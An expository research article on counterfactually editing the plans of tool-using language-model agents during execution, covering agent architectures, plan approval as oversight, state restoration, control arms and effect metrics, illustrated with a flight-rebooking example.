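# Editing the plans of tool-using language-model agents during execution

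## How agents plan, act and observe

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, which produces text by predicting how a given text continues. The surrounding software gives the model a task and a description of the available tools. The model can respond with a *tool call*, a structured request for an action such as a web search, a database lookup or a file edit. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text the model reads, and runs the model again.

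Many agents also work from a *plan*, a text or data structure that lists the agent's steps, subgoals or priorities. The model may write the plan itself, or a person or a second model may supply it. *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), a survey by Luo, Zhang and colleagues, describes the simplest scheme: the model drafts a list of subtasks and then solves them in order. This is easy to build but rigid, and early errors accumulate. Many systems therefore revise the plan as results come in, or write only one subtask at a time.

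To find out how far an agent's written plan governs its behaviour, an experimenter can change the plan between two tool calls and watch what the agent does next. The outcome is harder to interpret because the agent has also read the results of its earlier calls, which may influence its behaviour as much as the plan does.

### One run through the loop

Take a travel agent, of the software kind. An airline has cancelled the user's flight from London to Lisbon tomorrow. The user wants a replacement that lands before 6 p.m. and wants the hotel to know the new arrival time. The agent has this plan:

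1. Look up the cancelled booking.
2. Search for replacement flights tomorrow.
3. Book the cheapest flight that lands before 6 p.m.
4. Tell the hotel the new arrival time.

The model reads the task and the plan and produces a call to the booking system, which returns the passenger's name and the route. Whatever the environment returns after a call is an *observation*. The model reads this one and then produces its second call, a flight search. The search returns three flights: one landing at 10:55 for £210, one at 14:15 for £140, and one at 19:25 for £95. The third call books the £140 flight, and the fourth sends the hotel a message.

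In the booking call, "cheapest" came from the plan, the 6 p.m. limit from both the task and the plan, and the flight number from an observation. Suppose the experimenter changes "cheapest" to "earliest" in step three of the plan after the agent finishes step two. If the edited plan determines the next call, the agent books the £210 flight.

Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, write the choice of the next call in an agent that plans one step at a time as

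$$a_t \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is the user's request, the $a$'s are calls, the $o$'s are observations, and $\pi$ is the model regarded as a rule for choosing actions. The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples its choice, so the same inputs can give different calls on different runs. For an agent with a plan $p$ in front of it, one can abbreviate the *history* (everything the model has in its context from earlier steps, including its own reasoning) to $h_t$ and write $a_t \sim \pi(q, p, h_t)$. The edit replaces $p$ with $p'$ and leaves $q$ and $h_t$ alone.

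### Where the plan sits

That last formula fits only some agents. In others, the model that makes the next choice never receives the plan, or no model makes that choice. So the same edit can be quite a different intervention from one agent to another.

The most common design goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which lets the model produce "thoughts" between its tool calls. Formally, *ReAct* enlarges the set of possible actions from $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. A thought doesn't affect the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the context, where later thoughts and calls can draw on it. *ReAct* treats a plan like any other thought.

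An edit to a ReAct plan therefore changes only the text in the model's context. The model may then book the £210 flight, book the £140 flight anyway, or write a new thought with a different plan. An earlier thought may also contain the old plan, for example "next I will book the cheapest one", and that sentence stays in the history unless the experimenter removes it too.

*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) plans without observations, mainly to avoid resending the whole history to the model at every step. A Planner writes the complete list of steps before any tool runs, using placeholders such as #E2 for results that do not exist yet. Workers then run the tools and fill in the placeholders, and a Solver writes the answer from the steps and the evidence.

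In this format, the travel agent's third step has to be split into a request to pick the cheapest suitable flight from #E2 and a booking of the result, #E3. ReWOO's toolkit includes a separate language model, which could pick the flight. If the experimenter changes "cheapest" to "earliest" before the request is sent, the tool receives the changed request, because no model reconsiders the planned steps before the tools run them. A model still picks the flight, however, so the edit doesn't guarantee that it will choose the earliest one. The Solver also has some latitude in how it uses the plans, and Xu and colleagues found that performance improved when they told it to use them "with caution".

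LLMCompiler, introduced in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023), represents a plan as a dependency graph in which each node is a tool call and each edge marks a call that needs another call's output. For the question of how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to overtake Apple's, the graph has two searches that can run at once and a calculation that waits for both. The Task Fetching Unit, a queue that needs no language model, replaces placeholders with real values and dispatches each call when its inputs are ready.

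Edits have the strongest effect here. If the experimenter deletes a node that has not yet run, that call never happens, and if they change an argument, the tool receives the new one. The model can choose its actions again only if the system replans, when the planner receives the intermediate results and generates a new set of tasks. Edits are hard to time because the queue dispatches calls as soon as they are ready, and in one version it starts while the planner is still writing. The rebooking steps form a chain, so "after step two" is a definite moment, but in a wider graph a call with no dependencies may have been dispatched long before the experimenter tries to edit it.

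*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) splits web tasks between two language models. The Planner writes high-level steps, and the Executor turns them into clicks and keystrokes. After every Executor step, the Planner reads the current state and the previous plans and actions, then writes a new plan. In the paper's example, the Planner doesn't know at first who the top contributor to a software project is, so its first plan is to identify that person and follow them. Once the contributors page has loaded, the Planner adds the person's identity to the remaining steps. This is good engineering, but it makes the experimenter's job harder because the plan now includes what the agent observed, so the two are no longer separate.

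An edit to this agent's *active plan*, the version in force at a given moment, changes what the Executor reads for one step. After that, the Planner may keep "earliest" or restore "cheapest". If the edit arrives just before the Planner's turn, the Executor may never read it. Other systems replan less often. Otani and colleagues, for instance, tested agents that replan only when a call fails. They write the first plan as $P \sim \pi(q)$ and the revised one as $P' \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_k, o_k)$, which does not include the old plan as an input. Taken literally, this means that an edit to steps that have not yet run lasts only until the first failure.

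### Advisory and enforced plans

A plan is *advisory* when the executor receives it as text that the model may follow or ignore, and *enforced* when a program reads it and dispatches the steps. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, built both kinds of agent with the same models and tools. In Plan+ReAct, the model chooses a planning approach, writes a plan, and passes it to an ordinary ReAct loop. They call this plan "declared but unenforced", and on three of their four benchmarks fewer than half of the runs kept to its structure. In the other version, the model also declares an approach, but a fixed rule sends the task to an executor written for that approach. For example, one executor follows a complete plan without revising it, while another has an orchestrator hand subgoals to workers.

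Scoring the advisory runs required a checker that matches actions to plan steps and tests their order, allowing extra actions in between. The checker was not applied to the enforced runs, because the dispatch records already establish the order. Reordering the steps of an enforced plan therefore shows little about the model, since the program will always follow the new order. The model's behavior can still vary in how it fills in each step.

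Some plans are advisory because nothing enforces them, and others because their designers gave the executor discretion. Erdogan and colleagues describe their plan as a road map that leaves the Executor some flexibility. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) more explicitly instructs the executor to carry out the planner's subgoal when its premises are supported, and otherwise to report the evidence and ask the planner to reconsider. If an experimenter changes step three of the travel plan to booking a 7 a.m. flight that the search never returned, an executor with this prompt should refuse. An experimenter who only counts followed and ignored edits would treat that refusal as evidence against the plan's influence, even though the agent read the edited step and responded sensibly to it.

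### What approval of a plan is worth

Plan editing is of practical interest as a way to oversee agents. Some assistants show the user a plan, accept corrections, and then carry it out. Reviewing a plan is much less work than reviewing every tool call, but it is only useful if the plan controls the calls that follow.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with such an assistant on six simulated everyday tasks, including booking a flight from London to Amsterdam for the next morning and a return for the same night. About half the participants could edit the assistant's plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and the rest had to accept it unchanged. Independently of this, about half could supervise the execution by approving each proposed action, giving feedback on it, or replacing it with one of their own. The assistant's plan was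 correct for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three.

People were bad at noticing the flaws. Depending on the task and condition, 79 to 97 percent of participants who could not edit the plans said they trusted a flawed plan to give a correct outcome. Editing did not help people judge the plans better. On average it made the plans slightly worse, mostly because people damaged flawless ones. The quality of those plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale.

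The assistant turned each main step of a plan into exactly one action. In a currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, so the assistant missed one of them. No user who had to accept that plan got a correct result, compared with 10 to 13 percent of users who could edit it. Because the system enforced one action per step, splitting the step changed the outcome more or less mechanically.

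In other tasks, theaccuracy of the plan did not match the outcome. The plan for a credit-card repayment had a flaw, yet the assistant completed the task correctly 78 percent of the time without user involvement. (He et al. score trust in that plan as miscalibrated, which fits their definition, though users who trusted it were usually right about the result.) The plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the fully automatic assistant succeeded only 6 percent of the time because it tended to select an itinerary that did not match the request when carrying out one of the steps. Participants who could intervene during execution raised that to 22 or 23 percent. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so the success rates themselves should not be given much weight. Even so, the Japan task shows that a user can read and approve a correct plan and still get the wrong result.

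Plan quality had a correlation of 0.40 with correct execution across all the tasks. But there were only six tasks, and they differed in many ways besides their plans, so the correlation does not show how the same task would have gone under a different plan.

### Counterfactual edits

To establish that, an experimenter has to run the other plan. A *counterfactual edit* changes the plan and holds everything else fixed, including the task, the history up to the edit, the tools, and the state of the environment. In the notation above, the experimenter compares $\pi(q, p, h_t)$ with $\pi(q, p', h_t)$. These are distributions, because the model samples its calls, so a single run under each plan cannot separate the effect of the edit from chance.

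An agent's actions can match its plan even when the plan did not influence them. If the travel agent books the £140 flight under a plan that lists the cheapest flight, its actions match the plan perfectly, but many models would pick a cheap flight that meets the deadline without any plan. An executor's *default behaviour* is what it does on the same task when given no plan. Where the plan coincides with the default, a match is not evidence that the plan had any effect. Some experiments therefore include a run without a plan, as *From Plan to Action* (2026) does for programming agents.

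*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the thoughts and the worked examples in ReAct prompts, and attributes the agents' performance to how closely the examples resembled the task. It had been natural to credit the thoughts, because they were sensible, the agents' actions fitted them, and agents without thoughts did worse.

Yao and colleagues tried one of the earliest edits to the thoughts of a tool-using language model. When their agent was failing a household task in a text game, a person deleted one false sentence from a thought and added some hints to a later one. The agent then changed its actions and finished the task. This shows that edited text can redirect an agent during a run, but it is a single example. The hints also gave the agent information it had lacked, which may explain the new actions better than any control the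 plan had over them. Yao and colleagues left systematic study to later work.

*The Default Trap* (2026) comes much closer to the definition. Its experimenters picked moments in 160 customer-service and office tasks when two lookups were both useful and the agent could safely make either one first. They wrote pairs of plans that were identical except for one passage about priority, ran each plan twice from the same state and history, and added one run with no plan. Both lookups had to be useful so that the task alone would not determine the agent's choice. In the travel example, likewise, both the £140 and the £210 flight get the user to Lisbon in time, so the plan can affect which one the agent books. If the search had returned only one flight landing before six, "cheapest" and "earliest" would have led to the same booking, and an unchanged booking would not show whether the agent had used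 the plan.

Even when an edit clearly changes what the agent does at the edited step, its effect is harder to interpret one call later. The agent that booked the £210 flight receives a confirmation with a 10:55 arrival, and the agent that booked the £140 flight receives one with a 14:15 arrival. Their messages to the hotel then differ too, although step four is the same in both plans. By then the edit is affecting the agent through the confirmation, and a model that no longer used the plan at all could still send the hotel the right time.

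## Making the edit and running the branches

Changing the travel agent's plan takes a few seconds. The laborious part is making sure that the agent meets the same situation under both plans, down to the number of seats left on each flight. The *edit point* is the step boundary at which the experimenter changes the plan, and a *branch* is one continuation of the run from there. With the edit point after the flight search, the procedure goes like this:

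1. Run the agent under the original plan until it has read the search results. Fix the rule for choosing this point before looking at any outcomes.
2. Stop the agent before its next call. If the model has already produced the booking call, throw it away, because the model chose it under the old plan.
3. Save the environment (bookings, seats, sent messages, the clock) and the agent's context (everything the model would read next, and how many steps it has left).
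4. Write the edited plan, and find every place that holds a copy of the original.
5. For each branch, load the saved state into its own copy of the environment, check that it matches, and put in that branch's version of the plan.
6. Let the agent continue with working tools, the same model and the same settings until it finishes or runs out of steps.
7. Record every call with its arguments and result, every new version of the plan, and how the branch ended. Repeat steps 5 to 7 several times for each version.

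Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PAUSE*, tested a closely related procedure on agents that repair software. Their agents start without a supplied plan, and the edit inserts one just before the agent first changes the source code, which happens 60 percent of the way through the median run. In the live version, the software blocks the pending change, sends the task and the transcript to a separate planner model, and adds the resulting repair plan to the agent's conversation as a user message. The blocked change runs only if the agent proposes it again. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for agents, takes the same precaution when it forks a run from a checkpoint, discarding any saved model actions that were still pending.

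Each branch is a *live continuation* because the tools answer the agent's new calls in step 6. An experimenter who only wants to know the next call can instead show the model a *frozen history*, the recorded text of the run so far, with each version of the plan and collect one call per version. This does not require the environment and uses far fewer resources, but it cannot show whether the agent finishes the task.

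### Restoring the same state

A chatbot user can return to an earlier point in a conversation by deleting the messages after it. With an agent, deleting messages does not undo actions that changed something outside the conversation, such as installing a package or booking a seat.

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that a coding agent's files on disk and the memory of its running programs have to be restored together. If the experimenter restores only the files, the running programs still hold contents that no longer exist on disk, while restoring only the programs leaves them working on files that have since changed. The coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset their files with Git, a version-control program that does not affect running programs. Some agent frameworks save only the agent's logical state, so they cannot undo any of the effects of its commands.

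Databases and booking systems are harder to save and restore, since they may sit on someone else's server. *Planarian* (2026) requires state management to cover both local and remote state and to keep them consistent with the agent's context. Agent libOS, however, leaves the state of external providers out of its checkpoints. Some effects cannot be reversed. In an example from *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026), a school approves one purchase and the agent later authorises the payment. Restoring an earlier state changes what the agent will do next but does not undo the calls it has already made, so a second branch might pay again. For experiments, it is usually most practical to give each branch its own copy of a simulated service, because two branches that share a booking system could compete for the same seat.

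Experimenters can easily forget to restore the clock. The travel agent's user wants to fly "tomorrow", so a branch that runs after midnight will search for the wrong day. Canale and Soulis (2026) write a fixed date into the agent's instructions in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark built on restarting failed runs. Simulated users need restoring as well. A simulated user is often another language model with its own context, which will contain questions the agent asked in an earlier branch unless the experimenter resets it.

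The experimenter can return to the edit point by restoring a copy of the whole state saved when the run reached it, or by starting afresh and repeating the recorded calls. Restoring a copy is faster if the tools for it exist. In tests by Dong and colleagues, replaying took about 14 seconds per restoration, against about 2 milliseconds for their own snapshots, which store only what has changed since the last one. Replay needs no snapshot from the original run, so it works on old recordings, but the same calls may get different answers. If the £140 fare has gone up since the original search, the agent's context holds the old price and the booking system holds the new one.

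A replay therefore needs to be checked against the recording. Canale and Soulis re-execute every recorded action and require each observation to match the recorded one byte for byte before they change anything. This is enough for them because their simulated environment is deterministic, so the same calls from the same start always give the same results. In other environments, a file that the agent has not yet opened could differ without affecting any observation so far. Patel and colleagues compare the restored conversation, repository and step counter with the recording, and exclude tasks that fail this check. The counter matters because an agent that got its full allowance of steps back would have an advantage over the original run. For one of their agents, the replay failed in at least one round of the experiment on 37 of the 228 tasks that the agent had originally solved. Tasks that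 are hard to replay may well be unusual in other ways, so the results apply to tasks that an experimenter can restore.

### Finding every copy of the plan

The notation $\pi(q, p, h_t)$ treats the plan $p$ and the history $h_t$ as separate, but in most agents they overlap. The travel agent's plan may be in the prompt, in a to-do list that a tool maintains, in a memory entry that the software retrieves at each step, and in the agent's earlier thoughts. If the experimenter changes only the prompt, the model reads both the edited plan and the original. An unchanged booking may then only mean that the agent followed the original.

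Some copies of the plan are stored outside the conversation. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) describes InfiAgent, an agent that stores its plans, intermediate results and progress markers in a task directory so that it can resume after an interruption. The robot controller in *EMERGE-Policy* (2026) keeps its subgoals and their status in a file named PLAN.md. When a subgoal fails, the controller puts a recovery subgoal on a separate stack and deals with that before it returns to the plan, so an edit to PLAN.md could have no visible effect until the stack is empty. An edit should also preserve the status of completed steps. If the experimenter edits the travel plan after the flight is booked and the new copy marks every step as undone, the agent may book a second flight.

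Old thoughts are harder to edit, because they belong to the history that the experiment is supposed to hold fixed. If the experimenter rewrites them to fit the new plan, the history contains reasoning that the model never produced. If they stay, they can still influence the model toward the old plan. A search for the word "cheapest" will also miss a thought like "the 14:15 looks best", which follows from the old plan but uses none of its wording.

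The better option depends on the question. Rewriting the thoughts approximates a run in which the agent had the new plan from the start. Leaving them in place and announcing the change is closer to a user correcting an agent halfway through. *PAUSE* keeps the agent's earlier reasoning and gives it the new plan as a user message. A user message might influence the model more than a line in its own notes, so the record of an edit should include where the new text appeared.

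### Kinds of edit

The table shows six edits to the travel plan. They differ in how much an unchanged or changed call can reveal.

| Edit | Example | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a step | Delete "Tell the hotel the new arrival time" | Whether the agent still sends the message |
| Change a tool or argument | Replace "before 6 p.m." with "before noon" | Which flight the agent books |
| Reorder steps | Put the hotel message before the booking | Whether the agent writes to the hotel without a confirmed time |
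| Insert a step | Add "Check the baggage allowance" before the booking | Whether an extra lookup appears |
| Swap a priority | Replace "cheapest" with "earliest" | Which flight the agent books |
| Bury the plan | Surround the four steps with 300 words about airport lounges | Whether the agent still carries out all four steps |

Dropping the hotel step is a poor test because the user also mentions the hotel in the request. An agent that sends the message anyway may be following that request. The baggage lookup is much easier to interpret because nothing else in the task requires it. If it appears in the edited branches and not in the others, the plan is the likely cause. Reordering only makes sense for steps that do not need each other's results, which rules out most of the travel plan. The priority swap is the kind of edit used in *The Default Trap*.

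*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these edits on a larger scale, but made them before the run. It changed one of four inputs at a time: the user's request, procedural notes, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. Each change removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or introduced an error, giving twelve combinations.

The procedural notes include a rough plan that the software appends to the task's instruction. In the *missing* version, the plan lacks an essential step or the name of a tool that a step needs. The *incorrect* version misnames a tool or argument, or gives the wrong convention for counting items. The *redundant* version has at least 300 words of unrelated tutorials and tool lists, or surrounds the correct steps with digressions. One language model wrote the edits, and another checked that each edit changed only one input,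 kept the goal and left the task solvable. If an edit removed something the agent needed, the agent could get it by asking a simulated user.

Ten models attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers workflows across software applications. Each model did every task once unaltered and once under each of the twelve edits. Across all the edits, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. In a breakdown for five of the models, altering the procedural notes did more damage on APEX-Agents than altering any other input. Incorrect notes were the most damaging single edit, but only slightly worse than several others. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request caused by far the largest loss. The size of the drop varied widely between models. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash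 fell from 88.0 to 47.0, while Kimi-K3 fell from 40.0 to 39.0.

In one failure, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition added by subtracting the multiple paid for the target from the buyer's trading multiple, then multiplying by the target's earnings. The edit removed the buyer's multiple, 17.1, from a plan sketch in the earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings and answered $4.5 \times 466 = 2{,}097$ million dollars. The correct answer was $(17.1 - 4.5) \times 466 = 5{,}871.6$ million. This failure was fairly typical. Xu, Han and colleagues read 30 failures of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks that it had completed without the edit, and in 27 the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong.

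These results are good evidence that agents can act on faulty notes without checking them, but weaker evidence about how plans guide an agent during a run. The agent reads the altered note before its first call, so every later observation can differ too, and a lower score does not show at which step the note mattered. Each model also made only one attempt per version, so some of the 30 failures may be due to chance. APEX-Agents tasks come with no earlier conversation, so the generator invents one and then corrupts it, and the same 25 unaltered runs serve as the comparison for all twelve edits. Part of the loss may therefore come from adding any conversation, whatever its content, and the same could be true of the appended plans.

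*AgentPerturb* also shows why an experimenter should record how every branch ended. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, successful runs under an edit used 73 percent more tokens on average than successful unaltered runs, but the median barely changed. A few very long runs accounted for the increase. An experimenter who dropped the branches that ran out of steps could miss much of this effect.

### What to compare the edited branches with

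Even if the agent books the £210 flight in the edited branch, it might have booked it on a second try without the edit. To account for this, researchers can do an *unedited rerun*, in which they restore the state at the edit point, put the original plan back in, and let the agent continue again.

In *PAUSE*, Patel and colleagues took 178 tasks that an agent had originally solved, restored each run to its checkpoint and inserted a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. Ten tasks then failed, but ten also failed when they resumed the same runs with no plan. The failures without a plan occurred even though the agent was running at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness from a model's output, so experimenters still need reruns at that setting. Plans from a weaker model led to 26 failures, 16 more than resuming alone.

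The same control also strengthens the evidence that the plans helped. Of 223 tasks that the agent had originally failed, it solved 9 when it resumed with no plan, 12 with a plan from a separate call to its own model, and 79 with a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol. So having a plan did little by itself, and the gain came from what the stronger model had put into it. With the same GPT-5.6 Sol plans, the agent did about as well, solving 81 tasks, when it started over without its history but with a full allowance of steps. An edit that supplies a better diagnosis changes the agent's information as well as its instructions, and one cannot tell from a higher success rate how much each contributed.

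Reruns do not control for the effect of wording. Replacing "cheapest" with "earliest" changes both the meaning and the text of the step, and rewording alone can change a model's behavior. A *paraphrase* arm controls for this by giving the agent a plan with the same meaning in different words, for example "lowest-priced" for "cheapest".

Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, measured how strongly agents react to such changes. They took 1,530 questions in arithmetic, competition mathematics and multi-document research, and produced about 11,150 variants that were supposed to have the same answers. Some variants reworded the question, by paraphrase or by swapping in synonyms. The others altered the presentation, by reordering sentences, changing the layout or adding an irrelevant sentence. For each combination of model, benchmark and prompting method, the inconsistency rate of an edit $o$ is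 the share of the $N$ questions on which the agent's answer differs from its own answer to the original:

$$\mathrm{IR}_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_{o,i} \neq a_i^{\text{orig}}\right].$$

Zhang and Guo then compared rewordings with presentation changes that altered a similar amount of text. Rewordings changed the answer more often by an average of 19.7 percentage points, and they had the larger effect in 64 of 68 combinations.

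The size of that gap is uncertain. It shrinks to 11.1 points without the Qwen family, and it was only about one point on an eleventh model that Zhang and Guo had held back, even where they expected it to be clearest. A small model wrote the rewordings, so some may have changed the question's meaning. When a second model rechecked 1,486 of the judgments, its agreement with the first was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), and the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations. Zhang and Guo also edited questions rather than plans. Still, if rewording a question can change an agent's answer even a few percent of the time, an experimenter should not assume that rewording a plan is harmless.

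In traces from 1,800 runs of the eleventh model, rewording left the first action about as stable as presentation changes did, but from the second step on, the agent's thoughts moved further from those in the original run. A paraphrased plan might likewise pass a test at the first call and still change the agent's behavior later, so the paraphrase branches should run as long as the edited ones. They should also change about as much text, because a complete rewrite of the travel plan would be an unfair control for a one-word edit.

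The remaining arm has *no plan* and shows the agent's default behaviour. Suppose the agent books the £210 flight in 14 of 20 branches under "earliest", 3 of 20 under "cheapest", 4 of 20 under "lowest-priced" and 9 of 20 with no plan. Changing "cheapest" to "earliest" raises the share from 15 to 70 percent, while the paraphrase raises it only to 20 percent. Compared with the default of 45 percent, "earliest" makes the agent more likely to book this flight and "cheapest" makes it less likely. If the default had also been 14 of 20, the whole difference would have come from removing "cheapest", and adding "earliest" would have had no measurable effect. An agent given no plan may still write one in its next thought, so this arm removes only the experimenter's plan.

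In *PAUSE*, the rerun is also the no-plan arm, because the original runs had no supplied plan. In most plan-editing experiments these are separate arms, and leaving one out weakens the result.

### Replacing an action instead of the plan

Canale and Soulis use the same kind of reset to study a different change. Their agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock corrections for a simulated online shop. When an agent fails a task, another model reads the whole run and picks one step and a replacement action. The software restores the state just before that step, executes the replacement and adds its result to the agent's context. The same agent then continues the run from there.

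They do this five times, and another five times with the agent's original action at the same step. If $S(a)$ is the share of the five continuations that pass the final check after the software executes action $a$ at the chosen step, the score for replacing the original action $a_t$ with $a'$ is

$$S(a') - S(a_t).$$

Canale and Soulis call the second set of runs a placebo. It serves the same purpose as an unedited rerun, and the formula also applies to plan edits if $p'$ and $p$ replace $a'$ and $a_t$.

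On 62 failed runs, the highest-scoring of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, although its lead over the others was not statistically reliable. In placebo runs, the software restored a run to a random step and replayed the agent's own action. The agent then succeeded 27.7 percent of the time, even though these were failures that the agents had tended to repeat. In one case, a replacement refund led to no successes in five continuations, while the original action at the same step led to three. Without the placebo, the replacement would have seemed to have no effect, when it actually made things worse.

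The chance of recovery also depended on the step. At the steps the diagnosing models chose, the placebo succeeded 19 percent of the time in the first quarter of a run and never at the final step, where nothing is left to regenerate. An unedited rerun should therefore start from the same edit point as the branch it is compared with.

Repeating the same task more times helped less than one might expect. Using one continuation per replacement instead of five changed a model's overall score by only 3.2 points on average. By contrast, Canale and Soulis estimate that detecting a 10-point difference between two models would take about 84 tasks. An experimenter with a fixed budget should probably use more of it for additional tasks when measuring an average effect, though claims about a single task still require repetitions.

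Replacing an action, unlike editing a plan, leaves the agent's plan unchanged. If the experimenter replaces the £140 booking with the £210 one, the new booking's confirmation, with the 10:55 arrival, enters the history whatever the model would have chosen, but the plan in the agent's context still contains "cheapest". The continuation then shows what follows from a different booking, but not whether a different plan would have led the agent to make it.

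To keep plans out of their replacement actions, Canale and Soulis discard free-text fields such as the reason for a refund, shorten other text, and prevent tool results from repeating free text back to the agent. They write that a single replacement action "cannot carry a plan", but it can still give the agent new information. About half of the replacements made the agent read something it had skipped, such as a policy or an order, and these worked nearly as well as redoing the faulty action directly. The agent then chose its own next steps using the new observation. A plan edit adds no observations, and the £210 booking happens only if the model chooses it.

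## The first tool call after an edit

When the experimenter changes "cheapest" to "earliest" after the flight search, both branches reach the booking with the same history, so a difference between the bookings comes from either the plan or chance. One call later, the experimenter is comparing

$$\pi(q, p, h_t, a_t, o_t) \quad \text{with} \quad \pi(q, p', h_t, a'_t, o'_t),$$

where $a_t$ and $o_t$ are the call and the observation under the original plan $p$, and $a'_t$ and $o'_t$ are those under the edited plan $p'$. By then the plan, the previous call and its result can all differ at once.

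Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, relied on the same argument when they took single documents away from a search agent. They reused the recorded run up to the deletion and attributed any later change in the agent's behavior to the missing document. This is correct for the total effect of the deletion, but part of that effect comes through new search results. Only the agent's next query shows the effect of the deletion before any new results arrive.

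Even the first call after an edit may differ between runs by chance, because identical runs tend to diverge early. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, with simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same call. When two runs of a task differed, the first difference fell within the first two steps 60 percent of the time, though most tasks took only a few calls, so the difference could hardly have come much later. The models were fairly consistent about which tools they called and in what order, but less consistent about the arguments. Many of the differences in arguments were harmless, such as another date format. The booking test depends on an argument, the flight number, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand which differences in arguments count.

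Models' hidden states, the internal vectors from which they compute their output, also provide some evidence that the first call is a good place to look for an edit's effect. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had a model write a plan for household tasks in a text game, then fed it the recorded run with and without the exchange that contained the plan. They compared the hidden states just before each action. In Llama-3.1-70B, the average distance between the two versions was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. In a small exploratory set of Qwen3 runs, however, the distance grew over time. Leaving out the plan also shortens the history and shifts the position of everything after it, which can alter the hidden states by itself.

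### Two lookups that can come in either order

In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong label the two lookups A and B. The agent can use both and can make either first. In one task, it must find the highest-rated hotel under a price limit from a list of hotels in Paris. The A plan begins, "The investigation of ratings for the listed Paris hotels comes first." The B plan begins with the same sentence, but with "prices" in place of "ratings". Both plans then cover the budget, the hotel's address and a calendar reminder.

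The 160 tasks come from two collections of simulated work. τ²-Bench supplies 96 Retail and 28 Airline tasks, in which the agent serves a customer by looking up and changing orders or reservations. The other 36, from AgentDojo, involve travel, Slack messages, office documents and banking. Li, Ning and Kong used two wordings of each pair of plans and ran each wording five times, twice under each plan and once without a plan. They tested two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini ("Mini" below), for a total of $160 \times 2 \times 5 \times 2 = 3{,}200$ runs. Luna is the cheapest model in its series, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), so the results do not cover the strongest agents.

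Each run covers only a *decision window*, which ends when the agent makes one of the two lookups or when something else stops it. Preparatory lookups, such as finding the customer's account, do not end the window. There are eight possible outcomes:

| Label | What ended the window |
|---|---|
| A | The agent looked up A |
| B | The agent looked up B |
| BOTH | A single lookup covered both |
| OTHER | The agent looked up something else |
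| YIELD | The agent replied without calling a tool |
| WRITE | The agent tried to change something, or made a call outside the approved lookups, and the software stopped it |
| ERROR | The agent made an invalid call |
| BUDGET | The agent used up its ten responses |

All eight stay in the calculation. If the experimenters had dropped the windows that ended in neither A nor B, they would have missed any effect of the plan on whether the agent reaches either target.

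In most of these runs, the measured lookup was not strictly the first call after the plan arrived. In the Retail and Airline tasks, the plan was there from the start, and the agent usually had to identify the customer before making that lookup. The experimenters inserted the plan partway through only in the AgentDojo tasks, after replaying a saved series of lookups and checking that the results and the state of the applications matched the recording. Across the study, the models produced 8,045 responses in 3,200 windows, about two and a half per window.

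In one Retail case, Luna found the customer by email under either plan, read the customer's profile and then opened the order that the plan put first. Without a plan, it skipped the profile. Luna therefore had the same kind of information before the choice under both plans, but less without a plan. This makes the comparison between the plans clean, but slightly confounds the comparison with no plan.

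The AgentDojo version is closer to an edit during execution, but it adds a plan where there was none, so the history contains no old plan that the agent could revert to.

### Switching a plan and removing it

Write $p_A(P_A)$ for the probability that a window ends in A under the A plan, $p_A(P_B)$ for that probability under the B plan, and $p_A(\varnothing)$ for that probability with no plan. The *switching effect* is the difference that the choice of plan makes:

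$$D_A = p_A(P_A) - p_A(P_B).$$

The *removal effect* compares the A plan with the agent's default behaviour:

$$R_A = p_A(P_A) - p_A(\varnothing).$$

Adding and subtracting the default probability in the first definition connects the two:

$$D_A = \underbrace{p_A(P_A) - p_A(\varnothing)}_{R_A} + \underbrace{p_A(\varnothing) - p_A(P_B)}_{G_A} = R_A + G_A.$$

$G_A$ is the drop in A when the agent goes from having no plan to having the B plan. The identity holds for any three numbers, but it shows how a removal test can miss a large switching effect. If the agent already favours A without a plan, nearly all of $D_A$ comes from $G_A$, which a removal test of the A plan does not measure.

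This is what happened with Luna on the Retail tasks. It looked up A in 90.89 percent of windows under the A plan, 84.90 percent without a plan, and 0.26 percent under the B plan. In percentage points,

$$D_A = 90.89 - 0.26 = 90.63, \qquad R_A = 90.89 - 84.90 = 5.99, \qquad G_A = 84.90 - 0.26 = 84.64.$$

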